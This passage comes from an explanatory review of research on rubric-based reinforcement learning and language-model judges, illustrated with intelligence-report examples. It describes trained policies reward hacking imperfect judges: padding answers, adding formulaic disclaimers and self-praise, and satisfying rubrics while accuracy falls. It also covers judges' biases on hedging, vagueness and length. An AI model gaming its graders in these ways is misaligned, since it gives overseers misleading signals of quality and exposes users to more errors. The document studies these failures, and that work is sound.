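Because a panel of models can still be wrong, the researchers compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. In medicine, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect), the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. The weak judge was only slightly worse than the panel on this test, which used answers from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained to score well with it. A judge that does reasonably well on ordinary answers can do much worse on answers that training has adapted to its mistakes.

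### Credit for things that are not there

The researchers measured judge error with an exploitation rate. Over each stretch of training, they looked at the criteria that the training judge newly credited and counted how many of them all three panel models rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

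In medicine, the share of the policy's apparent improvements that no panel model detected in the answer rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training under the weak judge. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

The starting level of 39 per cent probably overstates early exploitation, because an inconsistent judge sometimes fails a criterion at one point and passes it later by chance, and each of these flips counts as newly credited. Chance alone would not make the rate rise by 26 points, though, so the increase is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level. Requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion also keeps the count down, because the training judge's pass is not counted if even one panel model agrees with it.

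In the medical run with the weak judge, the answers did get better at meeting the rubric at first. The panel's score rose from 24.6 to 37.9 per cent by step 250, then slipped to 36.0 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept improving. On a fixed set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the same policy peaked at 29.3 per cent and fell to 27.7, while the policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9 and ended at 31.6.

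To find out how the judge went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write a one-sentence diagnosis of each false credit, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. Three kinds kept recurring:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion.** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. In one diagnosis, the criterion required explanations of at least three items, and the judge passed an answer that merely contained several examples.
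- **Implicit content treated as explicit.** The judge fills in a claim or a reason that the answer never gives. One answer made a recommendation without the required explanation of why it was necessary, and the judge passed it anyway.
- **Imprecise matching.** The judge accepts a related concept in place of the one required or, like the lenient judge of Report B, accepts anything on the right topic.

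The grading instructions already required judges to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. The weak judge gave partial credit anyway, so clearer instructions may not be enough.

Each of these errors has an equivalent in intelligence analysis. The criteria and sentences below are invented and continue the earlier example of a country that may devalue its currency.

| Judge's error | Criterion | Sentence that could pass |
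|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Names an alternative and a sign that would reveal it | "The government may ration imports instead." |
| Implicit as explicit | Explains why confidence is moderate | "We have moderate confidence, given the available reporting." |
| Imprecise matching | Assesses the source of the reserves figure | "Reporting on the central bank varies in reliability." |

The sentence about imports is specific to this country but gives the reader nothing to watch for. The sentence on confidence would fit any report. A judge model with the background information that central banks sometimes hide their reserves might fill in the missing reason and give the writer credit for it. Well-informed human raters could make the same mistake, perhaps more easily than novices.

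Larger models had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) later used the same weak judge on a newer family of models. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them every 20 steps on questions from outside the training set. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the largest model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the weak judge kept rising to 72 per cent. The scores would not have moved in opposite directions if the weak judge were only too generous by a fixed amount.

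Yang and colleagues also found that the late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In science, every late answer reached the length limit. The team is also mostly from Scale AI and shares an author with the May paper, so this study is more a repeat under new conditions than an outside check.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled what the judge got wrong, which neither earlier experiment did, by deliberately adding a known fault to its scoring. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's normal score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise of itself. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the combined score and tracked the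 normal score separately.

In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature while the normal score stalled or fell. After ordinary training on medical conversations, the model scored 47.4 on HealthBench. With a bonus for blessings it scored 43.2, and with a bonus for self-praise it scored 36.1, which is below the untrained model's 42.8. Only the bonus differed between these training runs, so this is good evidence that rewarding an irrelevant phrase can lower real quality. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy didn't learn the feature in the other two settings because it was too rare in those subjects for the policy to produce it by chance. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a policy already does occasionally.

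A developer who suspects judge error can also look for signs of it in the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues propose measuring the self-internalization gap, which is how much less probability the policy assigns to an answer it wrote with the rubric in view once the rubric is hidden. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, it indicated stopping at step 250, where the panel's score peaked. The gap can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards answers written for that rubric.

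### A correct judge and an incomplete rubric

The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, so its medical run is better evidence about the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it.

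The panel's preference often reversed on the same question. Excluding ties, the panel had a clear majority both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts. On 304 of them, it chose the trained model when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't. It did the opposite on eight.

The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
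|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness, the quality closest to what a checklist measures, was the only one to improve. With a stronger training judge, overall quality fell less, but it still fell. On GPT-5.4's ratings, it dropped by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong judge, where quality fell least, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons.

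To look for an explanation, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 of the criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent, with the rest unclassified. Criteria for disclaimers carried 8.4 per cent, more than twice the 3.6 per cent for general checks of correctness.

That comparison is a little unfair to the rubrics, because nearly half of the weight was on specific statements, such as how blood volume changes in pregnancy, and a policy has to get those right to earn the credit. But these criteria test only the listed facts. If an answer states a listed fact correctly and adds three false claims, only the few correctness criteria can penalize the false claims.

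The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could mislead, wander or exaggerate. A rubric made up mainly of absence criteria would share the weakness of Barnett's "Flaws" method, which can miss a report that says too little. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to a point estimate. A rubric is one guess at what makes an answer good, and a policy optimized hard enough against it learns to satisfy that guess, even where the guess is wrong.

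The tradecraft standards also favor longer reports, because describing sources, expressing uncertainty and considering alternatives all add text. None of the nine standards is mainly meant to keep useless text out, although those on relevance and logic give a rater some grounds to object to it.

### What happened to the disclaimers

A typical disclaimer criterion asks whether the answer tells the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. By weight, the original model satisfied 25.6 per cent of these criteria and the trained model 60.4 per cent, the largest gain of any category.

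These figures come from the panel rather than the training judge, so they reflect disclaimers the policy actually wrote, not ones a lenient judge credited by mistake. Multiplying each category's weight by its gain shows how much that category added to the total score.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After | Change (points) | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 | +0.8 |
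| Lists items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 | +3.2 |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 | +6.2 |
| **Gives a disclaimer** | **8.4%** | **25.6%** | **60.4%** | **+34.9** | **+2.9** |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 | +0.6 |
| Is correct throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 | −0.3 |

For disclaimers the sum is

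$$0.084 \times 34.9 \approx 2.9 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{2.9}{13.5} \approx 0.22$$

where 13.5 points is the gain in the whole rubric score. Disclaimers therefore supplied over a fifth of the improvement from about a twelfth of the weight. Specific facts had almost half of the weight and supplied a little less than half of the improvement.

The most likely reason is that disclaimers are easy to guess. The policy isn't shown the rubric, so it has to learn what rubrics usually include. Like the stock paragraph added to Report A, advice to see a doctor can earn credit on many different questions, whereas a fact about blood volume earns it on very few. The content criteria also fit this explanation, since mentioning a topic gained more than listing items, which gained more than stating a specific fact.

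Another measurement by the researchers supports this. When they put the rubric into the untrained model's instructions, the panel scored the model's medical answers at about 75 per cent. The best policy from the weak-judge run, which didn't have the rubric, reached about 38 per cent. So the untrained model could already write much of what the rubrics rewarded, and mainly lacked information about which items would count on a given question. Training could supply that information most easily for the items that hardly vary between questions.

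Disclaimers were also easy for the model to discover. The original model already satisfied a quarter of these criteria, so a group of 16 answers would often include some with the right disclaimer and some without. Wang and colleagues found that policies exploited a planted feature sooner when it already tended to appear in good answers. On medical conversations, the feature most strongly linked to good answers became established at step 68, and the most weakly linked one at step 460. Careful medical answers often contain disclaimers, so disclaimers should be among the features exploited early, although this pattern rests on only six runs.

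The panel's average safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61 despite the extra disclaimers. The rating instructions favoured disclaimers, since a 4 meant that important caveats were missing and a 7 required appropriate caveats and no harmful guidance. If the new disclaimers had filled serious gaps, this rating should have gone up.

A fall of 0.15 on a seven-point scale is too small to show that answers became more dangerous. Some disclaimers may also have helped, while false claims elsewhere in the answers cancelled the benefit. The safest reading is that answers met disclaimer criteria more than twice as often, with no visible gain in safety.

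Mahmoud and colleagues point out that boilerplate can satisfy rubric criteria for disclaimers, but they did not count how often it did, so it is unknown how many of the new disclaimers were formulaic. Some may well have been valuable, since the original model missed three-quarters of the disclaimers the rubrics required, and someone with chest pain does need to be told to call an ambulance. A simple test would be to swap disclaimers between answers to different questions and ask doctors whether they notice. If they don't, the disclaimers contain no information specific to the case.

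### Longer answers and more false claims

Over the same run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The number of factual claims also rose, as did the number of false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues then checked whether these changes occurred together. They compared answers to the same question at eight points in training, because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would make comparisons between questions misleading. Answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The number of absence criteria satisfied was unrelated to length.

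Among the categories, disclaimers had the strongest correlation with length (0.42) and with the number of false claims (0.19). Training increased both disclaimers and false claims; the disclaimers did not make other sentences false. A reader who took the added disclaimers as a sign of extra care would therefore have been mistaken.

The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with presence criteria (−0.01). So these correlations show only that the policy wrote more sentences and made more mistakes in total, not that it became less accurate per sentence. Whether that is worse depends on how people use the answer. Someone who checks every claim may prefer the longer version, but a patient who acts on the advice, or a minister with ten minutes to read a brief, is exposed to every extra error and has to search more text for the important point.

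### The same policy on HealthBench

These results could be a quirk of RubricHub's model-written rubrics, so the researchers tested the same trained policy on questions from HealthBench. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put more of their weight (22.5 per cent) on absence criteria than RubricHub's do.

The pattern was the same but weaker. Answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly three. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality by 0.24. On the 718 prompts with a clear majority in both comparisons, the panel preferred the trained model on 68 per cent when judging with the rubric, and the original model on 57 per cent when judging without it.

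Disclaimers again improved most, from 45.4 to 56.2 per cent, only just ahead of lists. They carry 18.6 per cent of the weight, so they account for roughly 2 of the 6.5 points the policy gained. Rated safety changed by 0.03.

More balanced rubrics may do less harm, which would explain the weaker effect, but HealthBench can't confirm this because the researchers used it only to test a policy already trained on RubricHub. The result shows that the habits the policy learned from RubricHub carry over to new questions, but it doesn't show that training on physicians' criteria would have produced them.

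### Did the rubrics cause the decline?

The argument's main weakness is that it is correlational. Training raised presence scores, length and false claims together, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which caused which. They suggest changing the weights and observing the effect.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon. It used the same base model, medical collection and rubric-free instructions for comparing answers as Scale AI, but a different training judge. The standard rubric reward produced an even worse result than at Scale AI. The trained model won 3.1 per cent of comparisons with the original model, and its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6 to 25.5 per cent. In science, the trained model won 38.6 per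 cent of comparisons, close to Scale AI's 37.6 per cent.

They then had a language model increase the weights of the absence criteria. The win rate rose only to 8.5 per cent and answers stayed almost as long, which suggests that the imbalance of weights was not the whole problem. Adding two general criteria, one against padding and one against errors, gave a win rate of 4.3 per cent.

This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which rubrics give too little weight to the faults they list, but a stronger version could still hold. Extra weight on "does not fabricate eligibility criteria" does not penalize padding or false claims on other subjects. An overall verdict on padding also gives the policy little guidance when all 16 of its answers are padded, because they all fail and the algorithm has no difference to learn from. Ryu and colleagues had much more success when they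 graded answers sentence by sentence, so the form of the penalty seems to matter as much as its weight.

Scale AI also ran each training setting only once, so its results could be due to chance. The KAIST result makes that unlikely in medicine, as does *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which repeated medical training three times on newer models and found the same reversal each time.

That work also shows that a verdict can depend heavily on the judge. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's science answers in about 90 per cent of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in about 1 per cent. In creative and other writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. So rubric training does not make answers worse in every domain, and the science results deserve less confidence than the medical ones. Intelligence reports are probably closer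 to medical advice than to creative writing, because people act on them and a false or buried statement can do harm.

All the policies were small. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and Scale AI used it only to study judge error. A more capable policy would supply more of the facts that rubrics require and might rely less on filler. It might also be better at finding answers that a judge will accept. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

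Another problem is that the instructions for rubric-free judging were not neutral, even though they left out the checklist for each question. Judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. An answer could get a 7 for conciseness only if every sentence was necessary, so a policy whose answers had nearly tripled in length was bound to do badly on that scale.

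The correctness scale had a similar bias because it was based on the number of errors, not the share of claims that were wrong. An answer with one or two errors got a 5 and an answer with five or more got a 1, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower mark. In effect, the panel compared the answers under two sets of instructions, one that rewarded coverage and one that penalized padding and mistakes, and each produced the expected winner.

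The instructions still describe sensible preferences, since few patients want a longer answer with more errors. The completeness score also rose under the same instructions, so the judges were not marking the trained model down for everything. But the 78.4 per cent figure measures preference under a standard the researchers set. They compared the panel's criterion-by-criterion verdicts with those of human experts, but did not ask doctors which of the two answers they would rather give a patient.

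## How language-model judges treat hedged, long and stylised answers

Disclaimers multiplied in the Scale AI runs under rubrics that included criteria for them. A judge with a general preference for cautious answers could have had the same effect. Developers can rewrite a criterion, but a general preference would distort every score the judge gives, under any rubric. Most experiments that add doubt to an answer and change nothing else have found that language-model judges score hedged answers lower, contrary to the common complaint that they favour hedging.

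### The same answer with doubt added

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, a test built around epistemic markers, which are phrases that signal certainty or doubt. It uses the 20 certainty markers and 20 doubt markers that language models use most, such as "very confidently" and "I'm not sure". GPT-4o added these to existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally.

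The first part of the test has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each written in a plain, a certain and a doubtful version. The judge is given the question, a reference answer and one version, and decides whether that version is correct. Because it has the reference answer, it can decide without relying on expressions of certainty or doubt. The second part has 823 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, in all nine combinations of plain, certain and doubtful wording. The judge has to pick the right answer. It is shown each pair in both orders, because many judges favour answers in a particular position.

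To measure sensitivity, the researchers counted the verdicts that changed in either direction once a marker was present:

$$\text{switch rate} = (\text{correct} \to \text{incorrect}) + (\text{incorrect} \to \text{correct})$$

When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, expressions of doubt switched its verdict in 19.8 per cent of cases (19.4 per cent against the doubtful version and 0.4 per cent in its favour). The table shows results for all five judges, and its first three columns of figures cover the same correct GPT-4 answers.

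| Judge | Accepts plain version | Accepts doubtful version | Verdicts switched | Picks right answer, both plain | Picks right answer, doubt added to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 19.8% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 3.2% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 8.8% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 4.2% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 47.4% | 77.0% | 46.8% |

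In the paired test, all five judges penalised doubt. Llama-3-8B did worse than chance when only the right answer expressed doubt. When the judges assessed answers one at a time, only GPT-4-turbo did not penalise doubt. It accepted slightly more of GPT-4's answers when they expressed doubt, including more of the wrong ones.

The other judges rejected more wrong answers when those answers expressed doubt. GPT-4o rejected 82.1 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers in their plain form and 88.6 per cent in their doubtful form. But it also rejected more of the right answers when they expressed doubt, so it had not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

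Judges also penalise markers of certainty. When only the right answer in a pair sounded certain, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 90.9 per cent. Judges usually ranked plain answers first, then certain ones, then doubtful ones, so part of the penalty may be for any added phrase. When both answers expressed doubt, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed (93.1 per cent).

The 19-point drop for GPT-4o probably overstates the penalty for ordinary hedging. One of the doubtful answers in the test begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could take for a refusal and few analysts would use to introduce a key judgement. GPT-4o lost only 5 points in the paired test, where it had to choose one of the answers anyway.

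Human annotators did not show the same bias. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the answers to nine people, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent on plain answers, 87.3 per cent on answers that expressed certainty and 87.0 per cent on answers that expressed doubt. A sample this small could miss an effect of a few points, but would probably not miss one of 19 points.

The bias was also large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6 per cent of comparisons. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers, it won 22.8 per cent. An agency that chose between drafting tools this way could pick the worse one because the better one's drafts expressed uncertainty.

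### Tests since 2024

EMBER's judges are now old. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges, the newest from 2025. The study started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. A language model then made the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive, and a second model removed pairs where the rewriting had changed which answer was better, leaving 351. The study measured the share of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. A separate set of 291 pairs tested length in the same way.

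| Judge | Flipped by assertive wording | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% | 51.2% |

Stronger general-purpose models resist assertive wording much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, resists it least of the 18 models tested. Because the rewriting changed both answers at once, the results don't show whether the judges penalised doubt, rewarded confidence, or both.

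Some flips also reflect inconsistency rather than bias. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo were 1,087 and 118. Claude's 5.9 per cent may therefore include a lot of noise, so it is weak evidence that the best judges are biased against doubt.

Reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences and which return a number instead of a written verdict, show the bias more clearly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers. A good reward model that can do the task should rank the four combinations like this:

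$$r(\text{right, plain}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

All five models tested preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, when the order should be reversed. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the right answer was the hedged one. A model trained on such rewards would learn to state uncertain answers confidently, the opposite of what the tradecraft standards require.

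Fein and colleagues could remove much of this bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, did the same for plain ones, and took the difference as a direction *p* (scaled to length 1). They then subtracted from each new activation *h* its component along that direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Afterwards, the models still rated plain wording higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but rated hedged wording higher where they ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. So it seems possible to remove much of the penalty for expressing doubt without reducing a model's ability to identify correct answers.

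A smaller test had a similar result in a setting closer to report grading. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes simulated job interviews in which candidates gave identical technical content in a hedged or a confident tone. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged that candidates showed at least a basic understanding in 7 of 11 confident interviews, but in only 2 of 11 hedged ones.

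### Is it reasonable to mark doubt down?

A judge that can't check an answer has some reason to treat doubt as a bad sign. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. By Bayes' rule, a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by

$$\frac{0.247}{0.111} \approx 2.2$$

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent. A hedge is therefore evidence of error, unlike the stock paragraph in Report A, which does not change the odds. But the evidence is weak, because three-quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. A judge that relies on hedging will miss most errors and penalise many writers who were right to be careful.

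This defence doesn't apply to EMBER's factual questions, where the judge had the reference answer. It fits intelligence reports better, because nobody has a reference answer when a forecast comes out. Even there, uncertainty in a forecast is often justified. If an analyst gives a 60 per cent chance that the strait will close, and the evidence supports that figure, a judge that prefers "the strait will close" rewards a worse report.

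### Vagueness is treated differently

A formulaic hedge is often vague without expressing doubt about anything in particular. One example is Report B's statement that the country "may move to close the strait if tensions continue to rise". The evidence on vagueness points in the opposite direction from the evidence on admitted doubt.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour vague answers more than people do. They used 100 questions about research on language processing, most of them written by people. They rewrote answers so that one version made many broad claims and the other made a few specific ones, and collected three human judgements on each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the vague version more often than people did. Four reward models also did, and they disagreed with the human majority on more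 than half of the vague pairs.

In the researchers' example, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. They suggest that people penalise vague statements less in training data because such statements are harder to prove false. A judge could therefore mark down "I'm not sure the government will devalue" and reward "several economic pressures could affect the currency", even though the first gives the reader some idea of the analyst's confidence.

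Judges mostly give lower ratings to answers that say "I may be wrong", but some give higher ratings to answers that make no claim that could be wrong. The results also depend on which judge is used. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, including specificity and explicit uncertainty. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges with a severe position bias), so they differed mainly in how much weight they gave each attribute.

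Changing the judge model is riskier than it looks because two models may agree on which report expresses more uncertainty but disagree on whether that makes it better. An agency that switched to a newer judge could change how much caution its reports contain, even if its written standards stayed the same.

### Length

A caveat also makes a report longer, so a judge that favours long answers may reward it for that reason alone. Recent measurements of this preference differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured judges' preferences between answers and versions padded with filler, on a scale where zero means no preference. Three judges favoured the padded versions by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions (−0.12). Every judge usually chose a complete answer over a shorter one that had been cut off, so Claude wasn't just choosing whatever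 was short.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), by contrast, found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on a standard set of chat questions, with a largest value of 0.010. The paper warns against generalising from this result because it used one set of judging instructions and one way of varying length. The flip rates of 11 to 66 per cent in Zhou and colleagues' test (table above) suggest that the warning is justified. Their test is harder because it set length directly against quality.

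Trying to remove a reward model's bias toward long answers can reverse it. Fein and colleagues gave reward models arithmetic problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right answer of either 171 or 477 words. An older reward model was much more likely to choose the right answer when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, did worse when the right answer was long and sometimes preferred the shorter wrong answer. A model trained with these newer reward models might drop its stock caveats, but also the paragraph on what an attack on the oil terminal would change.

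A statistical correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its results. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the best-known version, from 2024, called the length-controlled win rate. The idea is to fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the quality of the two models and from the difference in length, and then to remove the length term. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + b\,\Delta L)}}$$

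where *q* is A's advantage at equal length, Δ*L* is how much longer A's answer is, and *b* is how strongly the judge responds to length. Suppose the fit gives *q* = −0.2 and *b* = 0.6, and A's answers are typically one unit longer. The sum is 0.4, and A wins about 60 per cent of the time. With the length term at zero the sum is −0.2, and A's corrected win rate is about 45 per cent. A looked better only because it wrote more. (The numbers are invented.)

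Correcting for length made model rankings harder to manipulate with verbosity and brought them closer to those from a large public vote. However, later work from 2024, summarised in the same paper, found that long answers win mainly because they contain more information. If good reports are longer because they discuss an alternative properly, the correction also removes some of the credit for that discussion.

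Correcting for length is also less useful in training than in ranking. Fein and colleagues point out that a correction fitted across many questions may not work when choosing among answers to the same question, which is the comparison reinforcement learning makes. The correction doesn't help much with rubrics either, because a judge with no preference for length will still give a long answer more marks if the extra text meets more presence criteria, as it did in the Scale AI runs.

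### When a criterion asks for a caveat

If "this assessment is subject to uncertainty" were added to a report that states its forecast flatly, a judge like those in EMBER, asked which version is better, would tend to choose the one without the sentence. Under the ten-point rubric from the worked example, the same sentence could earn 2 points for expressing uncertainty. The two judgments can be consistent, because choosing the better report is a different task from scoring one against a rubric.

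Judges can usually tell whether a feature such as a disclaimer is present, and, like the human raters in Melbourne, they agree on that more easily than on quality. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a study of models that translate and summarise disturbing material for courts, had three judges from different companies decide whether each output contained a disclaimer. Their agreement was 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed only coarsely on the quality of the outputs, so the researchers dropped that measure.

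Noticing a missing caveat seems to be harder. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) examined verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers to risky requests, such as estimating someone's credit score. Some answers were a single flat sentence with no warning, and the judge did not mention the omission even though its instructions told it to consider warnings. The evidence comes from a manual reading of some English and Hindi examples, with no count of such cases.

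If a judge overlooks missing caveats, answers get the same credit with or without one, so training doesn't reward adding them. A more accurate judge gives more credit to answers that include one. Better judging could therefore produce more stock caveats if the criterion requires only that a caveat be present. The rise in disclaimers under Scale AI's strong judge is consistent with this.

A rubric also seems to change how a judge reaches its overall verdict. When Cao and colleagues gave four judges a six-criterion rubric, the judges' earlier comparisons of the answers' attributes predicted their choices less well. That fits the idea that a judge can set aside its usual bias against expressions of doubt when the instructions call for them.

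But none of these experiments gave one judge the same hedged answers with and without a criterion for caveats, so the contrast is an inference from separate studies. The Scale AI panel's reversal comes close to such a test, but disclaimers alone can't explain it, because the trained model's answers also differed in length and errors.

Hedging can also pay when a judge checks each claim for errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images and has a judge compare its claims about what is visible. A policy could protect itself by writing that a coat is "red or brown". The training recipe therefore counts such hedges and reduces the reward *R* for each one above a free allowance:

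$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-0.1 \times \text{excess hedges}}$$

One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10 per cent, and five reduce it by about 39 per cent. This penalty is meant to exempt cases where "or" is the natural wording. An equivalent rule for intelligence reports would be much harder to write, because "the government may devalue or ration imports" can be either an evasion or an accurate summary of the evidence.

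### How training finds a bias

Wang and colleagues also timed how long a policy takes to find a judge's bias. In their setup, called CHERRL, the bonus described earlier enters the reward like this:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where *b* is 1 if a second judge finds the feature and 0 if not, and α is the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main runs).

They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the average gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and used the most common result.

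They also measured how closely each feature was linked to good answers before exploitation began. For the first 60 steps, they compared the odds of finding the feature in good answers (a clean score above 0.5) with the odds of finding it in the rest:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{good}) \,/\, (1 - P(\text{feature} \mid \text{good}))}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{not good}) \,/\, (1 - P(\text{feature} \mid \text{not good}))}$$

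A ratio of 1 means no link, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in good answers. The test scores in the table come from HealthBench for the medical runs and IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the others.

| Training questions | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | – | – | – | 47.4 |
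| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | None | – | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |

The link between good answers and early onset, mentioned earlier, holds within each set of questions. This is plausibly because ordinary training makes good answers more common, along with whatever tends to appear in them, whereas self-praise had to spread despite that effect. Self-praise also did the most damage in both sets, so a late onset doesn't mean a bias is harmless.

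Larger bonuses also led to earlier exploitation. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. By the same logic, giving caveats more weight in a rubric should make stock caveats appear sooner.

How quickly a feature spread after onset depended on how easy it was to write. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the particular words every time, blessings in 98.7 per cent of attempts, self-praise in 95 per cent and the fixed format in only 66 per cent. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly after onset.

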